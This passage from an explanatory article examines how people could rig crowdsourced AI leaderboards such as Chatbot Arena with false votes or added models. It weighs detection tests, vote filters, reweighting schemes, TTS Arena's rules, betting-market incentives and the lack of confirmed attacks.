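The operator can also look for accounts whose votes don't resemble anyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a likelihood test, which measures how improbable a person's votes would be if they were an ordinary user. The site estimates from past data how likely an ordinary user is to make each choice, then combines the probabilities:

test score = −2 × ln(probability of choice 1 × probability of choice 2 × ...)

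A voter who makes a series of unlikely choices gets a high score. The site simulates many honest voters and flags the account if fewer than 1% of them score at least as high.

Suppose someone votes in battles where the stronger model should win 75% of the time, and picks the weaker one in half of them. After 10 votes, this isn't very suspicious, because about 8% of honest voters would pick the weaker model at least that often. That share falls to 1.4% after 20 votes and 0.3% after 30, so the test would catch this voter between the 20th and 30th vote if they kept using the same account. Someone who casts three false votes and leaves would almost certainly escape.

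Someone who votes only between top models is even harder to catch. In November 2026, for example, the leader should beat the runner-up just 51% of the time, so a vote for either model is not unlikely enough to raise suspicion.

At the 1% cutoff, the test also wrongly flags about one honest account in 100 by design, or nearly 4,800 of the 477,322 users in the dataset. A stricter cutoff would flag fewer honest users, but attackers could then cast more votes before the site caught them.

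### Copying the ranking

In the experiments by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the test detected a naive attacker who always voted for the target and chose at random in other battles. But an attacker can use the public ranking to imitate ordinary users' votes in those other battles, so that only the votes on the target look odd. This attacker easily avoided detection.

To restore the test, Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the scores before publishing them, so that only the site knows the true scores. An attacker who copies the published ranking will then repeat its errors, while honest voters, who are judging the answers, will tend to follow the true scores. The site compares how probable a person's votes are under the true scores and under the noisy ones.

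Suppose model A really beats model B 60% of the time, but the published scores imply that B beats A 60% of the time. An attacker who copies those scores votes for B in 60% of battles between the two. After about 57 such battles, the attacker's votes would typically be 100 times as probable under the false scores as under the true ones, which would be fairly strong evidence against the attacker.

But publishing those scores would change the gap between A and B by about 140 points, when only 26 points separated first place from tenth in November. If the site only swapped the scores of the top two models, it would need nearly 6,000 votes between them to gather the same evidence. In practice it could combine weaker evidence from many pairs of models, so it wouldn't need that many votes on any one pair. The simulations still showed that adding more noise caught more attackers but also significantly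 changed the order of the published ranking.

Publishing a deliberately inaccurate ranking is strange for an evaluation site and hard to reconcile with open data. In *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy as of late October 2026, Arena promises that anyone can audit the leaderboard with publicly released data and code. An attacker could use the same data to estimate the true scores, unless Arena released less of it.

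### Filters that Min and colleagues tested

The simplest attacker votes for the target model whenever it appears and abstains from every other battle. Min and colleagues tried discarding a user's next 200 votes after a long run of identical responses, counting abstentions as responses. Even with a threshold of 100 identical responses, this removed 80% of the attacker's gain in rank, because an attacker who meets the target about once in 65 battles will often abstain 100 times in a row.

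The rule is easy to apply and probably affects few honest voters, though it could penalize someone who mainly uses the site to chat and occasionally votes. Attackers can avoid it by voting at random in some of the other battles, but this makes the attack less effective, so the rule hinders attackers even when it catches none of them.

Min and colleagues also tried the likelihood test on omnipresent rigging, in which the attacker uses every battle to help the target. The test detected the version that relies on the full record of past votes. When the attacker made about 20% of the votes look normal, detection accuracy fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. The version that uses only the published scores was hard to detect even without such changes. A real attacker on Arena would probably have to use this version, because the site publishes only part of its data.

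Another filter discards any vote in which the losing model had more than a certain chance of winning, according to past results. Because it doesn't depend on who cast the vote, it could work against an attacker with many accounts. With the cutoff at 70%, omnipresent rigging still raised the targets by six or seven places on average, compared with about 10 without the filter. A 90% cutoff made almost no difference, with the targets still rising nine or 10 places.

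| Attack | Gain with 90% cutoff | Gain with 80% cutoff | Gain with 70% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for the target, otherwise abstain | 5 places | 5 places | 3 places |
| Omnipresent, using past votes | 10 places | 8 places | 6 places |
| Omnipresent, using published scores | 9 places | 9 places | 7 places |

The filter would also distort honest results. If a model really wins 75% of its battles against another, a 70% cutoff removes all of its losses and none of its wins. The model would then appear to win every battle between them. Its score would rise, moving its predicted win rate further above the cutoff, and the filter would keep discarding its losses. A site could correct for this. Min and colleagues report how well the filter limits manipulation, but not how much it distorts an honest ranking.

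A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 147 points, so a false vote between two models in the top 10 would never trigger this filter.

### Changing how votes count

Filtering voters can't stop a company from adding models that make its own look better, since everyone may be voting honestly. Fleisig and colleagues instead propose changing how the ranking counts wins. They borrow the harmonic version of the Borda count used in Nauru's elections, in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Researchers have found strategic voting and nomination in Nauru too, but both seem far less effective there than under Kiribati's ordinary Borda count.

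For language models, Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by their head-to-head records. They then give each win a weight that depends on the winner's rank *r*:

weight = (1 − β) + β/*r*

When β is 0, all wins count equally, as in the usual ranking. When β is 0.75, a win by the first-ranked model counts fully, a win by the second counts 0.625, and a win by the tenth counts 0.325, so copies of a weak model have less influence on other models' scores.

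| β | Largest gain from added models | Average gain | Agreement with the usual ranking (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight but slightly increased the average. A β of 0.5 reduced both, so it may be the better choice if small gains matter more than rare large ones. Full harmonic weighting made the average gain considerably worse.

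The change also affects honest companies. The agreement figure of 0.946 means that about 40 of the dataset's 1,485 pairs of models switched order without any attack. Fleisig and colleagues tested this defense only against added models and left its effect on false votes to future work. It wouldn't obviously help against false votes, since a false win for a top model keeps most of its weight.

They also suggest looking for users whose votes keep helping the same model, and stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. To counter strategic prompting, in which people ask only about subjects that suit their favorite model, the site could sort prompts into groups and give each group equal weight. Hungarian prompts, for example, would then have the same total weight no matter how many people submitted them. But someone has to choose the groups, and a few votes in a rarely used language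 could have a large influence.

A more elaborate proposal measures how similar each prompt and answer is to the others instead of using fixed groups, so that repeated wins on similar prompts add less and less to a model's score. Fleisig and colleagues describe the mathematics but haven't tested the method, and they note that it may require a lot of computation.

### What the sites do now

Arena says less about its defenses than it used to. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, said in its policy that it made public its process for identifying anomalous users so that others could check it. Arena's October 2026 policy doesn't mention bots, logins, rate limits or vote filtering. Arena may well still have defenses in all these areas, and it announced a filter for anomalous voters in September 2025, but outsiders can't tell from the policy how strict the defenses are.

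Secrecy is justified because attackers who know the test can practice against it, but it also means that an honest company whose model loses votes to a filter can't easily check whether the filter was fair. Arena's FAQ has an open invitation to vote, which suggests that any rate limit is loose enough for most people not to notice.

Arena's policy does make it harder to enter many copies of a model. Arena now lists only first-party foundation models that are available to the public worldwide, and their developers must keep them accessible for at least 30 days after listing. Arena has also removed the April policy's sentence about showing new and leading models more often. It still reserves the right to adjust how often a model appears, so a new model might still be easy for an attacker to find.

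TTS Arena, which ranks text-to-speech systems, publishes much stricter rules. According to TTS Arena's *Voting*, people must sign in with an account at least 30 days old on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They hear two anonymous systems read a line and must listen to enough of each clip before voting. They can type their own line, but a vote counts only if the line comes unchanged from the site's random pool and hasn't come up before.

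The last rule stops attackers from choosing a prompt that reveals which system is the target, and from collecting each system's version of a line in advance unless they know what is in the pool. It also rules out strategic prompting. But the public ranking then reflects only the English lines that the site's operators put in the pool, instead of what people want to hear. Such a rule would do more harm to Chatbot Arena, which became popular partly because its users bring their own questions.

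The account-age requirement stops someone from voting with hundreds of accounts created on the day of a release. It is less of an obstacle to a company that knows its release date a month ahead. It also excludes honest newcomers.

TTS Arena also scores each vote for risk, using its timing and signals from the voter's device and network. It records suspicious votes but leaves them out of the ranking without telling the voter. Later it searches for groups of accounts that share a network address or device and favor one model, removes their votes and recalculates the scores. This should work well against one person with many accounts. It may miss a group of people voting from home on their own devices, and could wrongly flag students who share a university network.

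Because TTS Arena excludes votes silently, an attacker can't easily tell which votes didn't count, but an honest voter can't find out that their vote was excluded or appeal. TTS Arena hasn't said how well its rules work or how many votes it has excluded.

### Why anyone would bother

Fleisig and colleagues list publicity, funding and revenue among the reasons to want a higher rank. Users may choose a model partly because it ranks well, and investors may also notice its rank. These benefits go mainly to the company behind the model, which also has the most to lose if someone exposes the manipulation.

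Bettors have different incentives. Mousterou (2025) describes a market on the betting site Polymarket that used the Chatbot Arena leaderboard to decide which AI model was on top at the end of January 2025. On January 3, the odds were 83% for Google's Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT.

At those odds, a $1,000 bet on ChatGPT would have earned a profit of about $6,700 if it won, ignoring fees and the bet's effect on the price. In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, moving a model from second place to first took 45,000 prompts. At the same prices as before, with 100 prompts per account, this would cost about $1,025. The real gap between the models may have been larger, and the site's defenses might have caught the votes, but these sums could plausibly attract someone with no connection to either company.

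A bettor also needs the false ranking to last only until the market settles. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* makes this argument about online metrics in general. Castle, which sells bot detection and so has a commercial interest in the problem, thinks the risk is greatest when the market is large and the outcome is close. It found markets on Arena positions and on viewing hours on the streaming site Twitch.

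Castle became interested after a June 2026 case in which the timing of some streams of a Spotify song raised suspicions that they were linked to a bet. Castle says there is no public proof of a link. Such links are often hard to prove in betting markets because the person who profits may have no visible connection to the accounts that produced the activity.

Because the operator knows when a betting market will settle, it can look closely at votes from the last few days before then, or wait until afterwards to add unusual ones to the ranking. But delaying those votes could itself change who wins the bet.

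### The record

There seems to be no confirmed case of anyone using false votes to change a major AI leaderboard. In January 2025, the operators of Chatbot Arena said in a note published by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they weren't aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking, and no arena appears to have disclosed a confirmed attack since.

At least one person has claimed, in an anonymous online post, to have manipulated the site's ranking and made money by betting on it. People discussing the post put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. The site's team objected that an attacker might not notice their votes being filtered out, and promised a test to show that this kind of attack fails. The post later disappeared, reportedly because the team asked for its removal.

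The claim is plausible, given how little the attack might cost, but a winning bet doesn't prove it. The favorite may have won without any help, and the site may have discarded every false vote. The team's reply isn't conclusive either. As critics pointed out, the team described its defenses in general but didn't say they had stopped this attack. The operators could have settled the question by finding the votes in their records and recalculating the ranking without them.

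Better-documented disputes about the leaderboard concern what companies entered rather than how people voted. The clearest example involves a version of Llama 4 that Meta had customized to appeal to human voters. According to the statement Willison quotes, the leaderboard's operators released more than 2,000 battle results so that the public could see what had persuaded voters. There was no suggestion that the votes were false.

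Filters and rules aren't evidence of attacks either. TTS Arena may look for rings because it has had them or because it expects them. Some filters deal with innocent mistakes. According to its changelog, Arena began removing image requests from a text leaderboard in September 2025, where the models couldn't produce images.

Researchers have tested false votes only in simulations, to avoid corrupting a ranking that people rely on. This was responsible, but it means nobody outside Arena knows how many false votes would get past its real defenses.

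### What an absence of cases can show

The Arena operators' statement that they knew of no attempts is reasonable evidence that there had been no large, careless campaign by January 2025. They would probably have noticed thousands of votes for one model from a few accounts, because they can see which accounts cast which votes and several of the tested methods catch such voting.

This evidence reveals much less about a small or careful attempt. A hundred people who each cast three targeted votes would look almost the same as ordinary users, and an attacker who copied the public ranking passed the likelihood test. A gain of one place wouldn't stand out either, since models near the top often change places by chance.

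Outsiders have even less data for detecting manipulation. If Arena released 5% of its votes, the data would include about 16 of the 322 targeted votes that moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place in the simulation. The FAQ lists prompts, results and model pairings among the data that Arena shares, but it doesn't mention any label for the voter. Without one, nobody could tell that those 16 votes were connected.

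Arena also has reasons both for and against disclosing an attack. It sells evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, so it depends on people trusting its results. Announcing that it had caught an attacker could show that its defenses work, but might also make customers wonder what it had missed. Arena could give outsiders more evidence, without explaining its methods, by publishing how many votes it excludes for each model and how the ranking would look with those votes included.
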